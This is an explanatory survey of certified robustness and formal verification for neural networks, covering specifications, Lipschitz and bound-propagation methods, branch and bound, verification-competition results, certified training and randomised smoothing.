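# Certified robustness and verified behavioural guarantees for neural networks under distribution shift

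## What a guarantee about a neural network consists of

A neural network is a function whose parameters, often millions of numbers, are set by training on examples rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Tests show how the network behaves on the inputs tried, while a guarantee is a proved statement about inputs nobody has tried. The best-developed kind is certified robustness, a proof that a network's prediction stays the same when a given input changes by less than a stated distance. Other guarantees cover a whole range of inputs, such as a proof that a collision-avoidance network never steers an aircraft towards an intruder, or limit a rate, such as a proof that at most one output in a hundred breaks a given rule. Anyone who relies on such a model needs to know exactly what the proof covers and whether it still holds for future inputs.

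Anyone who wants a guarantee about a neural network must first choose which property to prove. For ordinary software, programmers can sometimes prove that a program computes a given mathematical function, as Alan Turing did for a factorial routine in 1949. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, considers this unrealistic for neural networks, because people train them for tasks they cannot define mathematically, such as recognising a cat. People can still define narrower properties, for example that small changes to a photo do not alter its label, that a robot stays below a speed limit, or that a vision system never reports that A lies on B, B on C and C on A.

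### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes a score Fᵢ(x) for each class i. The predicted class f(x) is the one with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest score. Scores have no natural unit, so a margin means little unless we know how fast the scores can change with the input.

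Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the field to two groups of researchers who independently found adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly, often imperceptibly, from legitimate ones and on which the model errs. A norm makes "slightly" precise by giving a distance between inputs. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both. The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

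For a linear classifier the safe distance has an exact formula. Each score is a weighted sum, Fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, so the difference between the scores of classes A and B is also a weighted sum, with weights w_A − w_B, and it shrinks fastest when the input moves directly against that vector. If the classifier predicts A, the ℓ2 distance from x to the nearest tie with B is

r = (F_A(x) − F_B(x)) / ‖w_A − w_B‖₂.

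Suppose a linear classifier has weights w_A = (2, 3) and w_B = (−1, −1) and no constant terms. The input (2, 1) scores 7 for class A and −3 for class B, so the margin is 10. The weight difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the radius is the margin divided by this length, which is 2. A move of 2 in the worst direction ends at (0.8, −0.6), where both scores equal −0.2, and no shorter move produces a tie. Multiplying all the weights by ten would raise the margin to 100 but leave the radius at 2. For ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weight differences, here 7, so the radius is about 1.43. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest of the values calculated for each rival class. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers instead prove a radius no larger than the true one, by bounding the network's outputs or by averaging its predictions over random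 noise.

### Specifications and verifiers

A claim about a radius is one kind of specification. A specification has a precondition (which inputs count) and a postcondition (what the output must satisfy). In an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, c is a picture of a handwritten digit. The precondition covers every image x in which each pixel is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in c, and the postcondition is that x and c get the same label. An input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample. In the book's smallest case, the function adds 1 to its input and the specification is that inputs up to 0.1 give outputs up to 1. This is false because the input 0.1 gives 1.1.

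A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a specification holds. It is sound if it never outputs "proved" when the specification does not hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness makes a positive result trustworthy but does not make positive results common, since a program that always outputs "unknown" is sound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gives two possible reasons why an incomplete verifier fails on an input, which the user cannot tell apart: the input may have an adversarial example nearby, or the method may be too loose to prove that it has none.

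### Three forms of statement

Guarantees differ most in the inputs that they cover. A local guarantee covers the surroundings of one given input x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

In words, no input within distance ε of x receives a different prediction. The next image needs a certificate of its own.

A global specification covers a whole domain:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)).

A guarantee about a neural network has the form "whenever the input satisfies the precondition P, the output satisfies the postcondition Q". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the verification problem in nearly this form. For a robot controller, P might be "there is an obstacle on the right" and Q "the controller does not choose to move right", over every state that the sensors can report. A local guarantee has the same form, with "the input lies within ε of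 this particular image" as its precondition. Whether a specification is local or global depends on how much of the input space its precondition covers. Robustness also has a global version. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, require that for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, the model either assigns both the same class or abstains on at least one. Abstention is essential because a classifier that uses two classes over a continuous range of inputs has a boundary between them, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together.

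A probabilistic guarantee allows failures and bounds their frequency:

Pr(Q(x, f(x))) ≥ p, for x drawn from a distribution D.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, an input drawn at random from D satisfies the property with probability at least p. Behavioural guarantees include both global specifications and probabilistic guarantees. A global specification whose precondition covers every input D can produce implies a probabilistic guarantee with p = 1. A probabilistic guarantee with p below 1 does not imply a global specification, because the remaining inputs may violate the property badly and the bound does not show which inputs these are. Local guarantees at a thousand test images imply neither a global specification nor a probabilistic guarantee.

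### Bounding a failure rate from trials

Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of traffic scenes or customer questions, so a value for p usually has to come from samples. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose 300 inputs are drawn independently from D and none produces a failure, as judged by a fixed procedure called the oracle. If the true failure rate were q, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. At any higher failure rate, this probability would be below 5%, so the experimenter can state at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

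When failures occur, the upper bound is the failure rate at which seeing that few or fewer would have a 5% probability. One failure among the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, and its upper end is 1.22% for the run with no failures. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that practitioners call the method exact because the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability, whatever that rate is, whereas several popular approximations can fall short. Exact intervals are wider than those approximations, or need more trials to reach the same width. Ruling out rare failures takes many trials in any case, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 without a failure.

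In such a result, the 1% describes the model's outputs and the 95% describes the procedure, which would give a wrong bound in at most one experiment out of twenty. Such a guarantee is a statistical certificate. Local guarantees can also be statistical, if the proof of a radius uses random samples. The property "no input in this ball changes the prediction" then covers every input in the ball, but the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong.

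### Certified accuracy

To summarise local guarantees over a test set, researchers report certified accuracy at radius ε: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that the prediction stays constant out to ε. Plain accuracy ignores perturbations. Accuracy under attack is the share that stays correct after known attack algorithms have searched the ball around each input for an adversarial example. On the same inputs and with the same permitted changes, these figures stand in a fixed order around the true robust accuracy, which is usually out of reach:

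certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy.

A verifier can fail to prove a property that holds, so *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) treats certified accuracy as an underestimate of robustness. It treats attack results as an overestimate because an attack can miss adversarial examples. For that reason, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

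These figures can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 44.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, though perhaps not at the same noise setting. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Its precondition lets the attacker put anything in a patch that covers 2.4% of the image, rather than limiting changes to a norm ball. With an existing defence, one network had a certified accuracy of 1.7% but classified 72.8% of the images correctly under an actual patch attack. After retraining with masked images, the figures were 53.5% and 80.9%. The attack targeted the undefended network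 rather than the defence, so 72.8% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy before retraining, and the true value could have been anywhere between 1.7% and 72.8%. The 52-point gain in certified accuracy may therefore come mostly from greater robustness or mostly from the method proving robustness that the network already had.

Those are separate qualities. Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability logically independent. Training on heavily altered copies of the examples can make a model hard to deceive while no method can prove that it is. A linear classifier, on the other hand, comes with an exact radius at every input, but if its margins are small relative to its weights the radii are tiny. (A certificate for a tiny radius does imply robustness out to that radius; it implies nothing about a useful one.)

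Training methods show the same split. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbations that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises a proved upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that adversarially trained networks usually do better under attack and on unaltered inputs but are hard to verify, while networks from certified training are easier to verify but less accurate. How hard a network is to verify depends partly on the verifier. According to Li and colleagues, complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small models with strong empirical defences, but most incomplete verifiers cannot. A certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues observe that a classifier that returns the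 same class for every input would be certified as robust on all of them.

### Distribution shift

Certified accuracy and the Clopper–Pearson bound both describe inputs from one distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training or test data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) represents these as a source and a target distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. Each splits into the distribution of inputs, D(x), and the labelling rule, D(y|x). The rule may be random, which allows for noisy labels and for inputs that do not fully determine the label.

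Under covariate shift, D(x) changes but the labelling rule stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Equipment faults have the same effect, such as a blurred camera or a software module that expects Celsius and receives Fahrenheit. Under concept shift, the inputs look the same as before but the labelling rule changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates this with classes that depend on a frame of reference, such as "high income", which means different things in different countries. The same paper lists prior probability shift, in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same. For example, more patients have influenza in winter, but with the usual symptoms.

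Inputs chosen by an adversary are also a distribution shift, and a difficult one because the new distribution depends on the model. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats an earlier comparison of statistical tests for several kinds of shift, including computed adversarial images, rotated images and missing classes. Adversarial images were the hardest to detect when they made up a small part of the data. Ordinary testing also gives little warning of them because, as Brau and colleagues note, small adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance.

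Local guarantees and global specifications do not depend on D, so their proofs remain valid under any shift, but a shift can change how much they cover. A night-time image can still be certified, but the share of night-time images that are certified may be well below the certified accuracy measured on daytime images. For a global specification, the danger is that an input falls outside the precondition, where the guarantee does not apply. Safety engineers call the conditions for which they make their claims the operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues stress that one cannot assume the claims hold outside it. Their example is a vehicle for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Concept shift also leaves a proof valid, but the postcondition may no longer describe the desired behaviour.

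A probabilistic guarantee is specific to a distribution D, so the bound from 300 clean trials covers only further draws from D. Extending it to a new distribution requires an assumption about how far that distribution is from D. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, well within the bound, a change in the weather that makes the failing inputs ten times as common raises the rate to 5%. An adversary who has found one failing input can submit it every time.

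## Proving a radius by bounding the network's outputs

A linear classifier has an exact radius because its margin falls at one constant rate in any given direction. In a deep network the rate differs from place to place, because the layers contain functions with bends in them. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A network with one input x and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Let its margin be

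m(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For any x, one of the ReLUs equals |x| and the other equals 0, so m(x) = 1.2 − |x|. The margin is 1.2 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at 1.2 and −1.2, so the true radius at 0 is 1.2. Nobody can simplify a network with millions of weights this way, so deterministic methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. A positive bound proves the radius, while a negative bound neither proves nor disproves it. In the example, the smallest margin between −1 and 1 is 0.2, so a radius of 1 holds, and we can check which methods are able to prove it.

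### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

If the margin m(x) has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d lowers the margin by at most L × d, so the prediction cannot change within a distance m(x)/L of x. The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but the product of its layers' constants is an easy upper bound. A ReLU layer has constant 1. In ℓ2 distance, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix lengthens a vector.

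The first layer of the example turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The last layer subtracts the two ReLU outputs from 1.2, which can enlarge a change by √2 again. Multiplying the two factors gives 2, so the radius is 1.2/2 = 0.6, half the true value. The margin actually changes at a rate of at most 1. The last layer reaches its factor of √2 only when both ReLU outputs grow together, and here one of them is always 0.

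With many classes it is convenient to bound the whole vector of scores F. By the Lipschitz margin theorem, which Brau and colleagues state for any ℓp norm, if F has constant L in ℓ2 distance, then the prediction stays the same within

r = (F_A(x) − F_B(x)) / (√2 L),

where A is the predicted class and B the runner-up. The √2 covers the worst case, in which a change in the scores lowers A and raises B by equal amounts. (For ℓ∞ the factor is 2.) The linear classifier of the previous section, with a margin of 10 and an exact radius of 2, has a weight matrix with spectral norm 3.86, so the theorem gives a radius of 1.83. Little is lost with one layer. With twenty layers of constant 2, however, the product exceeds a million and the certificate is worthless.

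Ordinary training does nothing to keep the true Lipschitz constant small either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average of roughly 150 per unit of distance.

Building the network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1 keeps their product at most 1 at any depth. Early work added the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. This penalty is zero when the weight matrix W is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector. However, the penalty only brings W close to orthogonal, so the constant can still exceed 1. Most later designs compute W from unconstrained parameters by a formula that guarantees a constant of at most 1. The Cayley transform, for example, takes any square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ and sets W = (I − A)(I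 + A)⁻¹. This W is orthogonal for every θ, so standard gradient descent can adjust θ without constraints.

LipNeXt, a 2026 design for models with a billion parameters, instead changes the training algorithm so that each update moves W directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found such an update for convolutions, the layers that slide a small grid of weights across an image. In place of convolutions, each LipNeXt layer multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts the result across the image and multiplies by Rᵀ. A shift only rearranges numbers, so the whole step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

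The choice of activation function also affects how tight the product bound is. GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU, sorts small groups of values in descending order. In the example, suppose the first layer outputs (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 returns −|x|. Every layer now has constant 1, the margin is still 1.2 − |x|, and the product bound gives the true radius of 1.2. ReLU can do the same in a layer that adds its input back to its output, since x − 2·ReLU(x) is also −|x|. The product bound is therefore loose largely because of how a network computes its function, and a designer can remove this weakness.

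Once the Lipschitz bound L is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network. The same L holds at every input, so Lipschitz bounds are also useful for global robustness. But the method requires a suitable architecture, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b lie within r of c, where c and r are vectors with one entry per input. The outputs then lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU maps the two ends of a range to the two ends of the new range. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

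For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting both upper bounds from 1.2 gives a lower bound of −0.8 on the output, so the method fails to prove a radius of 1. The calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. For a general radius ε the lower bound is 1.2 − 2ε, so the largest provable radius is 0.6, the same as the product of Lipschitz constants gives.

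Interval arithmetic gives a correct range for each neuron, but it ignores the dependencies between neurons, and the error grows with every layer. For a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything at a useful radius. Interval arithmetic is still used in training because it is fast and easy to differentiate.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves some of those links by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the tightest line above it joins the two ends of its graph:

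ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU's graph. If z keeps one sign over the whole ball, the neuron is stable and no approximation is necessary, because the ReLU equals either z or 0 there.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. The two bounds add up to 1 because the x terms cancel, so m(x) ≥ 0.2. This proves the radius of 1 that interval arithmetic could not prove. For a general ε the bound is 1.2 − ε, so the method can prove every radius below 1.2.

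CROWN, the algorithm on which the leading verifiers build, applies the idea backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with the upper line where the weight is negative and a lower line where the weight is positive, so the total cannot increase. The result is a linear function of the layer before. Repeating the substitution down to the input gives a linear function a·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of this function is a·x₀ + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in a. Over an ℓ2 ball, the length of a replaces that sum. Each ReLU needs its own l and u before its lines can be drawn, so the algorithm must run for the earlier layers first, which makes it slower than interval arithmetic.

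The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, but a poor choice gives a loose bound. For example, consider a lower bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) over the same interval. With slopes of 1 and 0, the bound is x, whose minimum is −1. With two equal slopes, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. The α-CROWN algorithm adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The search can stop at any point and still give a valid bound, because every slope in the range is valid.

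### Splitting into cases

Some robust networks can't be verified with any choice of slopes. For example, the margin 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with the two ReLUs as separate neurons, is always 0.3. But for x between −1 and 1, the best lower bound from a linear relaxation is −0.2, because the relaxation bounds the first ReLU from below and the second from above. If we consider positive and negative x separately, both neurons become stable, the ReLUs cancel and the bound is 0.3.

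The same split works on the main example. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is x, so the margin is 1.2 − x and its minimum is 0.2. By symmetry, the minimum on the negative half is also 0.2. Even interval arithmetic can prove that the margin is positive on each half.

Branch and bound is a general procedure that starts by computing a lower bound over the whole ball. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the ball according to the sign of that neuron's input, and bounds each piece. It discards pieces whose bound is positive and splits the others again. The process ends when no pieces remain, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds an input that violates it. For ReLU networks the process always ends, given enough time, because once every neuron has a fixed sign on a piece, the network is linear there and linear programming can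 decide exactly whether the property holds. With n unstable neurons there may be 2ⁿ pieces. If the network has few inputs, splitting the input ranges is often faster than splitting on neurons.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear relaxation on a graphics processor. Its β parameters let it use the constraint that each split adds. On a piece where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise it. A lower bound on the resulting function over the whole ball is therefore also a lower bound on the margin over the piece. The verifier tunes β together with the slopes, so it doesn't have to solve a slow linear program for every piece.

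### How hard exact verification is

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. More exactly, the problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A counterexample to the property being verified would be such an input. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, in this case by running the network once. No known algorithm finds solutions quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them.

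The proof shows that networks can encode logical formulas. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of such neurons, one per clause, is the number of failed clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't represent truth values, but a constraint on the output can exclude them, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with no failed clauses is then a solution of the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly solve every formula.

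The theorem is about the worst case over all networks and specifications, so it leaves open how hard any particular network is to verify. A trained network may have few unstable neurons near a given image, and many combinations of signs may never occur together. (In the two-ReLU example, no input makes both neurons positive.) ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has 300 ReLUs per network and so 2³⁰⁰ conceivable sign patterns. When researchers first tried to verify its 186 combinations of network and property, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186, often in a few seconds, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. Four verifiers also got every answer right on a test set of networks that encode 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables, built on the gadgets from the 2017 proof.

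Brau and colleagues conclude that complete verification cannot run in real time on networks of interesting size because it is NP-complete. Measured running times on image classifiers support that conclusion, but NP-completeness alone does not. It also does not restrict incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic, CROWN and Lipschitz bounds, which all run in polynomial time.

### What verifiers solve in practice

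The best evidence on speed and scale comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

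Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 tasks solved and no wrong answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. PyRAT was third with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It solved 1,551 tasks (46%), which suggests that branch and bound and careful engineering account for about half of the tasks the best tools solve.

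The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Task and network | Parameters | Time limit per property, 2026 | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
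| Sentence classification from embeddings, fully connected | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet photographs, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, networks with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 95.6% | 80.0% |
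| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 convolutional network | 138 million | 20 min on average | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks from certified training | not stated | 6 min on average | – | 63.3% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task on a network with 138 million parameters but only three-fifths of the tasks on transformers with fewer than 80,000. The large network had only 18 tasks, and some allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The transformers have just two or three layers, but attention combines its inputs in ways that linear functions approximate badly.

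The share of tasks solved also differs from certified accuracy, because finding a counterexample counts as solving a task. Every solved traffic-sign task was a counterexample, so in both years the tool proved none of these networks robust on any of the test images. The share can also understate a verifier's ability. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks, first removed images that basic CROWN could already certify, so the percentages cover only the harder images.

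α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, among seven ranked tools, solving 2,575 of 2,699 tasks (95.4%). Its overall share was lower in 2026 because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and it solved only 82.7% of tasks on the eight additions. On the 16 benchmarks used in both years, its share rose slightly, to 96.5%, so the lower overall share does not show that verifiers got worse. The individual properties changed even on the shared benchmarks. For instance, on a set of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, α,β-CROWN solved everything in both years, but with 39 proofs in 2025 and 45 in 2026.

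Some of the highest scores deserve suspicion. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 properties had both a reported proof and a counterexample. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The organisers did not penalise NNV for any of these under zero-tolerance scoring, but they counted 19 of its answers as incorrect when they allowed a small rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples.

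### Training for certifiability

α,β-CROWN cannot settle some networks, including some that researchers trained specifically to be certifiable. Such training typically surrounds each training image with a ball, computes bounds on the network's scores over that ball, and trains the network on the worst scores the bounds allow. The bounds usually come from interval arithmetic. It is the loosest method, but training adjusts the weights until the interval bounds become reasonably tight.

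That adjustment limits what the network can compute. Generalise the running example to m(x) = c − w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(−x) and let training choose c and w. Suppose we want a certified radius of 1 at x = 0 and also want the other class to win at x = 2. For the other class to win, c − 2w must be negative. For interval arithmetic to certify the radius, c − 2w must be positive, so no choice of c and w will do. Yet c = 1.2 and w = 1 meet both aims, as linear relaxation can show. Training on the loose bound would make this network flatter than robustness requires, and it would misclassify one of the points. (The product of Lipschitz constants leads to the same impasse, unless the designer changes the layers.)

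Current methods therefore train with a compromise and verify with something stronger. MTL-IBP adds the loss on adversarial examples to the loss on interval bounds, with adjustable weights. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six convolutional networks for the competition, which he describes as state of the art. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

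| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

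A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels, which is hard to see. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so classifiers certifiable at this radius are about ten points less accurate on unaltered photographs, and those certifiable at 8/255 are nearly forty points less accurate. Better bounds could recover part of that loss. Some of it may be unavoidable, because no classifier can be correct and robust at two differently labelled images whose balls overlap.

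At a radius of 2/255, the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the narrower network's, but a faster verifier could reverse the ranking. If all the wider network's undecided images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, while the narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. At 8/255, almost no images are undecided, so a faster verifier would hardly change the low certified accuracy, which is due to the networks themselves.

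Brau and colleagues put the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, nearly 40 points above a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Researchers usually measure this record at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The two figures come from different networks, and the record-holding one, which was trained on 300 million generated images, has no certificate.

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has valid certificates even before training, but the certified radii may be close to zero. An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε only if the correct class leads by more than √2 ε, so the loss has to reward margins of that size. One option is a hinge loss that stays positive until the margin reaches √2 ε. Another is to add an artificial "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 ε. A prediction is certified exactly when its class outscores "abstain", so certification becomes an ordinary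 classification problem. Some recent losses reduce the reward on images that already have ample margins, so that training concentrates on those near the threshold.

Certificates from Lipschitz networks are usually in ℓ2 distance and must be converted before they can be compared with the ℓ∞ figures above. For the CIFAR-10 photograph on which the 56-layer network's margin collapsed within 0.07, Brau and colleagues show a 1-Lipschitz network with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.24. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.24/√3072, or about 1.1/255. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, well outside the certified radius. ImageNet photographs have about fifty times as many values, so the same ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius about seven times smaller.

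More data helps both approaches to robustness. In some cases, generated images have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8 percentage points. But the returns diminish quickly. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a 10% gain would take four times as many images and a 20% gain sixteen times as many.

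## Proving a radius by averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing only requires the ability to run the network, whereas Lipschitz bounds, interval arithmetic and linear relaxation start from its weights and need a separate treatment for each kind of layer. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with the network, and returns the most common class. If that class has a large enough majority, no small change to the input can change the result, whatever the network's internal structure.

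Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The noise is Gaussian: each input value receives its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr(f(x + noise) = c).

The small network from the previous section has the margin 1.2 − |x|, so it predicts class A between −1.2 and 1.2 and class B elsewhere. With σ = 0.5, 98.4% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall in the A region, so g(0) is A. With σ = 2, only 45% do, so g(0) is B although f(0) is A. Smoothing therefore creates a new classifier, which performs badly if there is too much noise.

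### From differential privacy to a tight radius

The first certificates of this kind for networks large enough for ImageNet came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a method of publishing results from a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds enough noise that changing a single record barely alters the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. They chose the noise so that, for any two images x and x′ within a given distance and any set S of outputs,

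Pr(output for x is in S) ≤ K · Pr(output for x′ is in S) + s,

where the constants K and s depend on the amount of noise. It follows that moving from x to x′ cannot lower the average score E_A of the predicted class below (E_A − s)/K, or raise a rival's average score E_B above K·E_B + s. The prediction therefore stays the same if E_A > K²·E_B + (1 + K)s.

The argument is valid but loose. Suppose σ = 0.5 and class A gets 99% of the votes. The standard formula for the noise in differential privacy then gives a certified radius of about 0.28. Bai Li and colleagues soon proved a larger radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone, which is 1.16 in this example.

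Their theorem needs two numbers: a lower bound p_A on the winning class's share of the votes and an upper bound p_B on the share of every other class. The smoothed prediction then cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

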